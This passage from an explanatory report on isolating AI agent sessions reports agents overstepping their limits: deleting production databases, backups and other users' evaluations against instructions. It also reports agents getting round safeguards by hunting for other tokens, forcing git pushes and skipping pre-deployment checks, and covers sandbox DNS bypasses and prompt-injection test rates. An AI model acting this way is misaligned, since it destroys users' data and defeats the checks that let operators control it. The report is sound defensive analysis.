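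A program also sends a message out of the sandbox when it looks up a server's numerical address, which it must do before it can connect to the server by name. Docker Sandboxes originally applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to these lookups. Docker treated this as a vulnerability in June 2026. MITRE's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) records it with a reference to version 0.33.0.

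Amazon AgentCore's Sandbox mode still allowed DNS lookups, which Amazon said was intentional. In terms of non-interference, Amazon treats lookups as a permitted channel, while Docker doesn't. The difference matters mainly for preventing data leaks. A mistaken lookup will rarely damage another session, but a company would be wrong to assume that the sandbox has no outside contact.

### A partition for each session

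Restricting the address and the credential still leaves sessions A and B using the same service. To keep them apart, the service needs a separate area for each session. In a storage bucket, A's area can be a folder that only A's token can open. On a package server, all sessions can read the approved packages, but each session's uploads go to its own private area.

ChatGPT's package service shows what can happen without such areas. ChatGPT runs code in containers that have no direct internet access and can't contact other accounts' containers. When the code needs a package, the container gets it from an internal service. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found that containers of different accounts could exchange data through this service. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) dates Check Point's report to 8 September.

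TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the service let containers attach metadata to its entries. One account's container could read what another account's container had written moments earlier. Check Point demonstrated this by passing email data from one account to another. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the channel was no longer available when Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down that instance of the service.

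Check Point's demonstration was deliberate, but sessions that share write access can also interfere with each other by accident. If two sessions save their build settings under the same entry, the second may overwrite the first. The containers needed only read access to download packages.

In a database, the partition can be a schema, which is a named group of tables. The following commands for the PostgreSQL database give session A its own login and schema. The session can read the company's price table but not change it.

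```sql
CREATE ROLE session_a LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
    VALID UNTIL '2026-12-10 17:00+01' CONNECTION LIMIT 3;
CREATE SCHEMA session_a AUTHORIZATION session_a;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shared TO session_a;
GRANT SELECT ON shared.prices TO session_a;
```

A credential's expiry time applies only to new logins. If an agent opens a connection at 16:59 with a credential that expires at 17:00, the connection stays open after 17:00, so the operator also has to close the agent's connections when its session ends.

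Even with read-only access, A can block B. If A starts a transaction, reads the price table and never finishes the transaction, an administrator who wants to add a column to that table has to wait. Any later request from B to read the table queues behind the administrator's, so B has to wait too. A time limit on idle transactions prevents this. PostgreSQL also has no built-in limit on how much disk space a login can use, so A's tables could fill the disk that B's tables are on.

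Many companies keep a development database for trying things out and a production database for real customers. Replit, whose agent had erased a customer's production database, now separates the two automatically, according to @IT. This protects customers from the agents, but if agents A and B share a development database, A can still delete the tables that B is testing.

### Quotas on outside calls

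Some services can't be partitioned because they belong to someone else. Suppose the company buys exchange rates from a provider that allows 1,000 requests a minute. A's code requests the same rate in a loop without pausing and uses up the allowance. B's requests then fail, although B has made only three.

The proxy can prevent this because all requests pass through it. With 20 sessions, the simplest rule is 50 requests a minute each, but that wastes capacity when most sessions are idle. The company could instead guarantee each session 30 requests a minute and leave the other 400 for whichever sessions need them. A could use up those 400, but not B's 30. The proxy must be able to identify which session sent each request, which is another reason to give each session its own token.

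A limit on the number of requests doesn't necessarily limit their cost. One request to start a large cloud server can cost more than thousands of requests for exchange rates. For paid services, the proxy would need to track spending as well.

### One database write, check by check

Suppose the user in sales asks A to raise the German list prices by 3%. The price table covers several countries, and B is using its French prices. A's code leaves out the condition that would limit the change to Germany:

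```sql
UPDATE shared.prices SET price = price * 1.03;
-- missing: WHERE country = 'DE'
```

The company uses the partition above and has put a gateway in front of the database. The gateway is a proxy that accepts database commands over the web, adds the right login and passes them on. A's command goes through the following checks.

The network rules let the sandbox contact the gateway but not the database itself, so A's code can't bypass the other checks. The command is going to the gateway, so the sandbox lets it out.

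The gateway confirms that the token is valid and belongs to session A, then connects to the database with A's login. If it used session B's login by mistake, A would have access to B's partition, just as a wrong session ID can put two users in one microVM.

**Quota.** A may send 200 commands a minute, and this is the twelfth.

A's login has permission to read the price table but not to update it, so the database rejects the command with the error "permission denied for table prices".

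The first three checks all let the faulty command through. Each would have stopped some other mistake, but only the table permission protects B's prices from this one.

The model receives the error, copies the price table into A's own schema and repeats the update there, still without the condition. All 4,000 prices in A's copy are now 3% higher, including the French ones, but B reads the original table and gets the right figures.

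The sales user wants the new prices to take effect, so the company needs a permitted way to merge A's copy into the common table. A program compares the copy with the table as it was when A started and lists the differences. The list contains 4,000 changes, but only 1,100 prices are German. A reviewer might notice this, or the program could automatically reject changes outside Germany. If neither happens, the wrong French prices reach B through the permitted merge.

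The partition turns an immediate change into a proposal, as a git branch does for code. This works well for tables that the company can copy easily. For a table of several terabytes, or a booking that has to take effect at once, A would need permission to change the live data.

### IsolateGPT and separate components

Permissions can also separate the parts of a single agent system. An agent may use one company's component to read spreadsheets and another company's to order supplies. If both run with all of the agent's permissions, a faulty spreadsheet reader can place an order.

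IsolateGPT, a research system, isolates such components and lets them interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* compares the design to how an app store keeps apps apart. In the example, the spreadsheet reader could ask the ordering component for ten boxes of paper, but it couldn't log in to the supplier's website or read earlier orders. The ordering component could check the request against its own limits before acting on it.

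According to the survey, IsolateGPT's tests showed that the design protects against compromised apps, data theft and unintended changes to the system. The overhead was below 30% on most of the queries tested. That adds less than six seconds to a 20-second task, though a waiting user could still notice the delay.

The interfaces reduce the ways one component can affect another, but they can't check whether a permitted request is correct. If the spreadsheet reader misreads "1.250" as 1,250 and requests that many boxes, the request still has a valid form, and only a quantity limit or a person would catch the error.

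### Who sets the permissions

The main objection to this view is the work involved. If 20 sessions a day each use six services, someone has to define 120 sets of permissions a day, and a set that is too narrow interrupts the agent. The easy solution is to allow more access than necessary. According to @IT, Docker warns that blocking everything by default and then adding a long allowlist is closer to allowing everything than it appears.

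Rules written by hand also have gaps. One study in the survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of allowed actions instead fails by blocking legitimate actions that nobody thought to include, and those failures are at least visible.

Tools for setting permissions can weaken the isolation between sessions. Docker's release notes imply that before version 0.51.0 of Docker Sandboxes, a command to change one sandbox's network rules applied to all sandboxes if the sandbox name was empty. A script with a blank variable could have changed the rules for every session on the machine. The command now returns an error if the name is empty.

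Supporters reply that people don't have to write permissions for each session. Anthropic's and 21st.dev's platforms issue session tokens automatically, and PORTICO withdraws them automatically. A script would normally run the PostgreSQL commands above and fill in the session's name. The company has to decide only once what a sales session needs, and 20 sessions then take no more work than one.

That first decision is harder to automate. The system AgentBound derives permissions from the source code of the programs that connect agents to tools. These permissions reflect what a program can do, which may be more than the task requires. A database tool that can delete tables would get permission to delete them even if A only had to write a report. Someone who knows the task still has to narrow the permissions.

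Research has paid little attention to mistakes in the permissions themselves. The survey found that all the enforcement methods it reviewed assume that whoever writes the rules is honest, and that none address errors in writing them. It also cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and found no access-control paper that deals with this. If A has permission to change the German prices and decides, without being asked, to round them all to whole euros, every check in the example will allow it.

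## Do mistakes need as strong a boundary as attacks?

Many of the boundaries described so far come from computer security, where engineers assume that someone is trying to get through. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake isn't trying to get past a boundary, and engineers disagree about whether that difference should change what they build.

Those who favour modest boundaries argue that mistakes happen differently from attacks. An attacker who wants to escape from a container usually has to find a flaw in the kernel or the container's settings and write code to exploit it. A faulty cleanup script runs an ordinary command on the wrong target, and the command works because nothing forbids it. On this view, a private folder, a memory limit and a narrow credential stop nearly all mistakes, and a separate kernel adds overhead for little benefit. Some safeguards are narrower and block only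 particular commands. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list rules that block git commands that discard local work, unless the user asked for that, and commands that tear down cloud infrastructure, unless the user asked for it by name.

Those who favour one strong boundary reply that nobody knows in advance what generated code will do, and that an agent may read text in which an attacker has hidden instructions. An agent could make an honest mistake and later follow a hostile instruction in the same session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it misunderstands what an action will affect, it takes more initiative than the user wanted, hostile text redirects it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. Its defence in all four cases is to block the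 action.

### Accidents that people have reported

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small language model to solve code-breaking puzzles. The model could run Python on a server that kept its variables between calls. Some of its programs needed far too much memory. One tried to build a list of every six-character string of printable ASCII characters, which would have held about 735 billion strings and taken up roughly 40 terabytes. The server ran the code without checking it, and the container ran out of memory and crashed. A crash could have ended several of the 32 attempts in a training step, but the researchers don't report whether attempts shared a container. They recommend time limits, memory limits and a list of permitted instructions.

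In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app for SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's account says the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent ran the destructive commands after some queries came back empty. The users had told it eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent said recovery was impossible, but the users got the data back. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, and the app was a demo that held real data. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming the deletion and calling it "unacceptable".

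PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and cites the PocketOS founder, who says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which does not name the customer, but Tom's Hardware connects it to PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The token covered the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made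 by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to both.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes another case from 2026. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

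In March 2026, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* recorded an accident with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Alexey Grigorev wanted to move one of his websites onto the same infrastructure as another. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure. During the move, the agent deleted the live system, including its database and backups.

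Mergify published a developer's account of an agent that deleted 29 git worktrees during a cleanup, along with the developer's uncommitted work. The agent had used `--force` to override git's usual refusal.

| Accident | What the sessions or services shared | What would have stopped it | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory crash | Possibly a container | A memory limit for each attempt | The researchers |
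| Replit | One database for testing and live use | A test database of its own and no login for the live one | The customer and Replit |
| PocketOS | One token for the whole account | A token that excludes production, or a sandbox that cannot read the token file | The customer and Railway |
| Evaluations | Permission to end any user's jobs | Permission to end only the user's own jobs | Anthropic |
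| Two websites | One set of infrastructure | Separate cloud accounts, with access to only one | Grigorev |
| Worktrees | One repository and disk | Write access to one worktree | The developer |

None of these accidents required a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. A microVM with the same logins and attached folders would have allowed every accident in the table except perhaps the memory crash. An ordinary container with a suitable memory limit would also have confined that crash to one attempt.

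Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) describes a mistake an agent made while probably running in a virtual machine. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026, an investor asked it to tidy his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Cowork's virtual machine doesn't protect folders that the user attaches. The investor got the photos back because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Docker sells a rival sandbox, so it has an interest in telling such stories.

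These cases favour the view that a modest boundary is enough for mistakes. But tests of shared namespaces by Li and colleagues showed that a program can accidentally exceed a container's memory limit.

### How many sessions one command can reach

A calculation with invented numbers shows where each boundary helps. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, that 1 session in 1,000 runs a destructive command, and that 20 sessions share each workspace. Ten destructive commands then run each day, and each reaches the 19 other sessions in its workspace:

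$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 19 = 190$$

If every session has its own workspace, the 19 becomes 0 and no other session is affected. The figure of 190 counts a session twice if two commands reach it. Counting each session once, the average is about 188.

The result depends on several assumptions, which a more general formula makes visible:

$$E = N p \,\bigl[(1-q)(k-1)\,r + q\,m\bigr]$$

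Here $E$ is the average number of other sessions affected per day, $N$ is the number of sessions and $p$ is the chance that a session runs a destructive command. Each workspace holds $k$ sessions, and $r$ is the fraction of the others that such a command harms. For damage outside the workspace, $q$ is the fraction of destructive commands that hit an outside service, and $m$ is the number of other sessions that depend on that service. The simple calculation assumes that $r$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.

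If a destructive command harms only half of the sessions in its workspace, the total falls from 190 to 95. Outside services matter far more. Suppose that one destructive command in ten hits a database that all 10,000 sessions use. With separate workspaces, an average of 9,999 sessions a day are still affected, because one command reaches all the others. Sharing workspaces adds only 171. Separate workspaces would prevent less than 2% of the damage, so the company would do better to fix the database permissions first.

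Checking each command before it runs stops some destructive commands. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. If the ten daily commands were equally easy to recognise, human approval would reduce the 190 affected sessions to about 164, and the classifier would reduce them to about 21. Real accidents may be harder to recognise than a planted command. The classifier's 17% miss rate on actions from real sessions was measured on only 52 examples, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

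The same arithmetic can estimate what a separate kernel adds, again with invented numbers. Suppose that each session has its own container, that 100 containers share a host, and that 1 destructive command in 1,000 happens to crash the host's kernel. This affects an average of one other session a day:

$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 99 \approx 1$$

In this example, private workspaces keep 190 sessions from being affected, and a microVM for each session protects one more. Now suppose 1 session in 10,000 runs an attacker's code and half of these attacks break out of the container. That makes one attack a day, which affects about 50 other sessions on average. The attacker could also read or change those sessions' data, not just interrupt them. With these numbers, attacks are almost the only reason to give each session a separate kernel. Accidents would be as strong a reason only if they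 crashed kernels about 50 times as often as assumed here.

### Agents that work around obstacles

The argument for a modest boundary assumes that an agent that makes a mistake won't look for a way past the boundary. This fits what Anthropic calls honest mistakes, in which an agent mistakes a shared resource for its own or a live system for a test system. It fits less well when an agent takes too much initiative. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, a pre-deployment check failed and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

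The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did something similar when it used a token it had come across. Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of a milder case. When a server rejected Claude's push to a git repository, Claude should have checked what had changed there, but it immediately repeated the push with `--force`. The forced push lost nothing that time because it replaced only Claude's own earlier commit.

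Each of these agents met an obstacle and tried to get around it, but none attacked anyone. This suggests that, for accidents, whether the agent can lift a restriction itself matters more than the choice between a container and a microVM. An agent can add `--force` to a command, use a token in a readable file or ignore a warning in its instructions, but it normally can't change a memory limit enforced by the host or grant itself database permissions it lacks. Above all, the developer at Karakun recommends branch protection, a git server setting that rejects direct pushes to the main branch. It applies equally to pushes from a person, an agent or a forgotten script, and it doesn't require a virtual machine.

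Better models may change the kind of accident a boundary has to stop. According to Anthropic, weaker models tend to fail in obvious ways because they misjudge the situation. Stronger models err less often but more readily find unexpected routes to the goal, sometimes past limits that nobody had spelled out.

In Muzsai and colleagues' experiments, small models given a hint about a puzzle often tried every possible solution, and some of their programs exhausted the memory. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 used the same hints to write efficient code. A memory limit is the right defence against the small models' mistake.

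Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview takes reckless or destructive actions less often than earlier models, but that the consequences tend to be more dramatic when it does. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places. In the formula, $p$ falls, but $m$ rises because people give a better model wider access and watch it less closely. In 2026, Anthropic also reported that some of its models had crossed the boundaries of their test environments.

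Those who favour a modest boundary can point out that such behaviour seems rare. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, automatic monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). These attempts were never subtle and often failed. However, a session contains many completions. If each session had 200 and each attempt fell in a different session, a rate of 0.01% would mean attempts in 2% of sessions. The 200 is an invented number, and Anthropic's 0.01% is an upper limit.

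Anthropic found these attempts most often when the model lacked access it needed for its task or when a fault prevented it from finishing. A boundary that is too tight may therefore encourage the behaviour it is supposed to contain. It can also encourage people to get around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because every new capability needs its own configuration. In Anthropic's 2026 usage data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission prompts switched off. Those users were avoiding prompts rather than sandboxes, but an operator who makes a strong boundary inconvenient can expect some people to switch it off too.

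### When hostile text can reach a session

The other side's strongest reason for treating mistakes and attacks alike is the risk of hostile instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this risk with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review in the Codex agent. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review system, but an operator who runs agents from several companies still can't assume that hostile text never works.

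A session that reads only the company's own files is less exposed than one that reads web pages and incoming email, so an operator could give only the second kind a separate kernel. The operator would then have to classify every session correctly before it starts. A session that analyses spreadsheets may seem safe until a user uploads one from a customer. Giving every session its own kernel avoids the need to classify them, which may be worth the extra memory for a company whose sessions usually read outside material. A company whose agents work only on its own code, for users who trust each other, gains less.

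### Why case reports can't settle the dispute

The PocketOS deletion shows that an agent can use a token it finds on a disk to do damage. Case reports like this one can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Docker lists at least ten incidents with six coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026, which would be alarming if there were ten thousand sessions in that period but negligible if there were a billion.

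The reports are also a selective sample. People write about deleted databases but rarely about minor slowdowns, and they can't write about a wrong total that nobody noticed. Accidents that a container stopped usually go unreported too. The published cases therefore come mostly from agents with weak boundaries or wide permissions, which makes them poor evidence of how well stronger boundaries work.

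Some cases are also uncertain. Docker repeats a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The AI Incident Database lists a case from August 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 reportedly ran a migration meant for a test database on a production one. The database cites several pages about the case, but they appear to rest on one developer's post.

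Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and from deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of graphics processors. Such records show what agents attempt before any damage occurs, but evidence from a single blocked command is still anecdotal.

Anthropic has also compared larger groups of sessions. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages can't be used as estimates of $p$, because they cover only sessions that already looked suspicious. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. Finally, Anthropic was comparing ways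 of approving commands, not boundaries between sessions.

To settle the dispute, operators would need to count the leaks per session for each type of boundary. For each leak, they would need to record what it damaged, how many other sessions it reached, and whether a mistake, too much initiative or hostile text caused it. They would also need to count the commands each boundary stopped, since otherwise an untested boundary would look as good as one that had stopped many accidents.

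Comparing leak rates across existing systems could mislead operators, because companies tend to put their riskiest work behind their strongest boundaries. MicroVMs could show more leaks per session than containers even if microVMs were safer. Randomly assigning similar sessions to containers and microVMs would avoid this problem.

In the invented example, an accident gets past a container about once in a million sessions. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that, an operator would have to run about three million sessions without an accident getting past the container. At 10,000 sessions a day, this would take 300 days, so several companies would probably have to pool their records.

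## What should survive the end of a session?

If the operator keeps session A's environment, files or notes, a mistake made in session A can affect session B days later. The simplest remedy is to destroy everything when a session ends, as AgentCore does with its microVMs. The next session then starts from a known state, and the operator doesn't have to predict which leftovers could do harm.

The main objection to destroying everything is that later sessions have to repeat work. If 200 sessions a day each spend four minutes downloading a repository and installing packages, that adds up to more than 13 hours of preparation a day. The agent also loses what it learned in earlier sessions, such as which of two similar tables holds the current prices. And if it has to rewrite the same script every day, it could get it wrong each time, so destroying everything can cause errors as well as prevent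 them.

### Environments that a cloud service reuses

AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, in response to requests. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, Lambda first prepares an environment and runs the function's start-up code. It then runs the handler, the part that answers the request, and freezes the environment. When another request for the same function arrives, Lambda can thaw the environment and run only the handler. A start from scratch can take from under 100 milliseconds to over a second. AWS says that typically fewer than 1% of requests need one, so most requests run in an environment that an earlier request has used.

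The following function adds up the numbers in a request.

```python
rows = []                        # runs once, when the environment starts

def handler(event, context):     # runs for every request
    rows.extend(event["rows"])
    return sum(rows)
```

Session A sends 100 and 200 and gets back their total, 300. Session B then sends 50. In a new environment B gets 50, but in A's old one it gets 350, because the global variable `rows` still holds A's numbers. A developer who tests each request in a new environment will never see this error. In Trend Micro's *What is AWS Lambda?*, a developer admits to a similar mistake, using global variables for values that should have been different for each request.

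Files in the temporary folder also survive, up to about 10 GB, and so do unfinished background processes. Lambda freezes these processes along with the environment, so a script that A left running pauses while the environment is idle and resumes as soon as B's request arrives.

A crash clears only some of this. Lambda restarts the function's language runtime, such as Python, which removes the old variables but doesn't empty the temporary folder. If A filled that folder and crashed, B may find it still full. Lambda ends every environment after a few hours, even one in constant use, but a busy function can answer thousands of requests in that time.

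AWS's *Best practices for working with Amazon Lambda functions* encourages developers to reuse the environment between requests by keeping database connections open and storing unchanging files in the temporary folder. Elsewhere, AWS warns against keeping sensitive state in the environment and recommends recalculating it for each request. A developer can do both by keeping only what is the same for every request. This is harder if the function runs code from agents, because what ends up in global variables and temporary files then depends on each session's code.

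In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a mode that gives each tenant (a customer or user of an application) separate environments. Until then, developers had to either separate tenants in their own code, which AWS calls "bug-prone", or create a copy of the function for every tenant, sometimes thousands of them. AWS re:Post's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, adds that a shared function leaves all the cleanup to developers, and that written advice can't replace a boundary the platform enforces.

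In the new mode, each request must include a tenant identifier. Lambda looks for a free environment that belongs to that tenant and creates one if there is none. AWS's *Tenant isolation* says this can limit the damage from users' code that "might be incorrect or malicious". However, all tenants have the same permissions, so if the function can write to a database, one tenant's code can still change another's records there.

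Two sessions of one tenant can still use the same environment, which AWS presents as an advantage because it saves start-up time. The company could separate sessions by sending a session ID as the tenant identifier, but every session would then need a new environment, for which AWS charges extra. AWS also limits the number of environments, and idle ones count towards the limit, so a company with many short sessions could reach it quickly.

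### Package caches and cloned snapshots

Package caches can carry a fault into an environment that is otherwise new. When Python's installer, pip, compiles a package, it saves the result and reuses it in later installations. Suppose session A compiles a package with an unusual option set in an environment variable. If session B shares the cache and installs the same version, it can get A's build even though the option isn't set in B. An operator can avoid this by building the packages once and giving every session a read-only copy.

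Snapshots save more time because they also preserve a program's memory. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that loading code, filling caches and opening connections tend to account for most of the start-up time on services like Lambda. Restoring a snapshot skips these steps. ITPro's *AWS Lambda SnapStart update speeds up application cold starts* reports an example from AWS in which start-up fell from just over six seconds to under 200 milliseconds.

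According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot contains the memory of all running processes. This includes the state from which any random number generator calculates its next number. Python's `random` module sets its state when a program first loads the module, so if this happens before the snapshot, every machine started from the snapshot will draw the same random numbers.

Suppose sessions A and B run the same code to pick 500 of 20,000 invoices at random for an audit. If their machines start from the same snapshot, and it includes the random number generator's state, both will pick the same 500. The company will think it has checked about 1,000 invoices, and neither session will report an error.

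Destroying both machines afterwards doesn't help, because the state they share existed before either session began. Strictly speaking, this isn't a session leak, since B would have picked the same invoices if A had never run. Comparing B's results with and without A therefore wouldn't reveal it.

Developers can make the machines' random numbers differ again with runtime hooks, which are pieces of code that run just before Lambda takes a snapshot or just after it restores one. AWS's *Handling uniqueness with Lambda SnapStart* recommends that customers who supply their own base image use a hook to discard any saved random state. The hook has to reset every generator in the program. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has its own, so resetting only Python's `random` would leave NumPy's numbers identical. Developers also have to check connections that the program opened before the snapshot,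 because AWS doesn't guarantee that they still work after a restore.

### Files, scripts and notes kept on purpose

Some products need to keep state between sessions. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* gives the examples of a coding assistant and an AI notebook, whose users expect to find their work where they left it. If each user has a persistent workspace, a mistake in one user's session doesn't affect another user's files. It can still affect the same user's next session, where the agent may take a half-converted table for finished data.

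A workspace keeps everything the agent doesn't delete. With saved notes and scripts, the agent chooses what to keep, and it can distort information in the process. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent worked from its notes in a later one. The notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

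Saved scripts can also pass faults on to new scripts. In a study that Lin and colleagues cite, agents developed reusable procedures over several rounds, partly from earlier ones. Removing the harmful procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. An operator who finds a bad script therefore needs to know which later scripts derive from it.

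### Conventions that reach the wrong user

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one user's harmless instruction changes the answer another user gets. It tested two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It saves each question with the background knowledge and code it used, then retrieves the four most similar saved entries as examples for a new question. The researchers tested it on the medical databases MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent, from a research framework called MURMUR, is an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace and can see all its users' conversation histories.

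The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the first user but wrong for a later one. They sorted them into three types:

- **Semantic:** the first user gives a term a special meaning, for example by counting microbiology cultures as lab tests. The next user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and gets a list that includes cultures.
- **Transformation:** the first user wants the result in a certain form, such as "zero" or "nonzero". The next user asks how many hospital visits a patient had and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
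- **Procedural:** the first user wants a certain method, such as counting each patient only once. The next user wants to count every procedure but gets a ranking based on the number of patients.

Yang and colleagues paired each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject. They used only tasks that the agent solved correctly without the convention in its memory, so they could attribute a changed answer to the convention. They ran each pair three times.

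The researchers then repeated the test with a cleaning step. Before the system stored a record, GPT-4o rewrote it to remove instructions that applied only to the first user. If GPT-4o couldn't separate those instructions from the rest of the record, the system stored nothing. The table gives the percentage of later runs that the convention changed, before and after they added this step.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types |
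|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3 → 28 | 68.9 → 47 | 44.4 → 41 | 59.6 → 41 |
| eICU | 88.9 → 63 | 66.7 → 7 | 63.6 → 50 | 70.7 → 33 |
| Slack | 83.3 → 0 | 20.0 → 7 | 66.7 → 7 | 57.4 → 6 |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the conventions existed only as text. In the medical records, cleaning removed the instruction from the text but left it in the saved code. The medical records database, MIMIC-III, has 17 tables, and more than half of the questions require combining at least three of them. The researchers think the agent copied more of the saved code there because such queries are harder to write from scratch. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove from the medical records because they shape the whole program and no single line contains them.

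Most of the failures were wrong answers that came without warning. Before cleaning, 98% of failures in eICU were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. The share of wrong answers was lower in MIMIC-III, at 59%, partly because that database is more complicated and altered code was more likely to crash on it.

These rates don't show how often users of a real system would get wrong answers. The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later questions that resembled the first. EHRAgent retrieved four of the five records in its memory, so it was very likely to retrieve the misleading one. With thousands of records in memory, it would probably retrieve such a record much less often. If it did so for one question in 50, and this changed 60% of those answers, 1.2% of all answers would be affected. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may also be better at recognising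 that an old instruction doesn't apply.

### Stored code with a real mistake in it

The conventions in this experiment weren't mistakes when the first user introduced them, but mistakes could spread the same way. EHRAgent selects records by how similar their text is to the new question, so it retrieves a faulty program as readily as a correct one. The cleaning step would probably be less effective against a bug, since it looks for instructions that belong to one user, and a bug usually leaves none.

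In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent seems to have made a real mistake. A user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration between the first and last measurements, ignoring its direction. The agent's code instead subtracted the lowest of all the measurements from the highest. The cleaning step removed the user's request from the text but kept the code. The next user asked for the signed change and got 26 instead of −1. If the agent had only carried over the first user's convention, the answer would have been 1.

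A single case doesn't show how often this happens. Some mistakes would never enter the memory because the code crashes or the first user complains. The mistakes that do enter are mostly ones nobody noticed, and the system saves them as successful examples.

### Private facts in shared memory

A shared memory can also disclose information to the wrong person. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 scenarios in which several people at an organisation use the same agent system, for example to schedule meetings or decide whether a patient can leave hospital. Labels on each fact show whether the agents should use it for the task and which people may know it. Nobody in the scenarios is trying to steal information, and agents can complete every task without disclosing anything they shouldn't.

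The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Between 79.6% and 100% of the runs failed, depending on the model and how the agents were arranged. The measure is strict, because a run fails if even one fact reaches the wrong person, is unsuitable for the message it appears in, or is missing. When one agent serves everyone, every run fails by definition.

In one arrangement, each person had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers gave every agent a private memory and access to a shared one. They also varied how strict the agents' privacy instructions were. The strictest told the agents to write only what everybody on the team was allowed to see. With memory, the share of necessary facts that the agents gathered rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the instructions. But the share of restricted facts that reached someone who shouldn't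 have them also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

The agents rarely disclosed personal facts unrelated to the task. In single-agent tests, they disclosed 0.2% of these facts, compared with 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts. A medical appointment, for example, is a private detail when the agent only needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11.

Gupta and colleagues count a fact as disclosed if it leaks in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run may be lower than these percentages. When people checked a sample of the benchmark's labels, they agreed with 80.6% of the ones that state who may know a fact, so some of the counted leaks are open to debate.

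PiSAs also differs from Yang and colleagues' experiment in that its memory lasts for only one run. Its figures therefore describe how information spreads among people during a task, not what a later session inherits. They suggest that newer models still can't reliably judge what belongs in a shared memory, even with explicit instructions. Nobody has yet shown whether newer models copy old conventions less often than GPT-4o did.

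### Separate stores, labels, expiry and review

Operators have four main ways to limit what a stored record can do to a later session.

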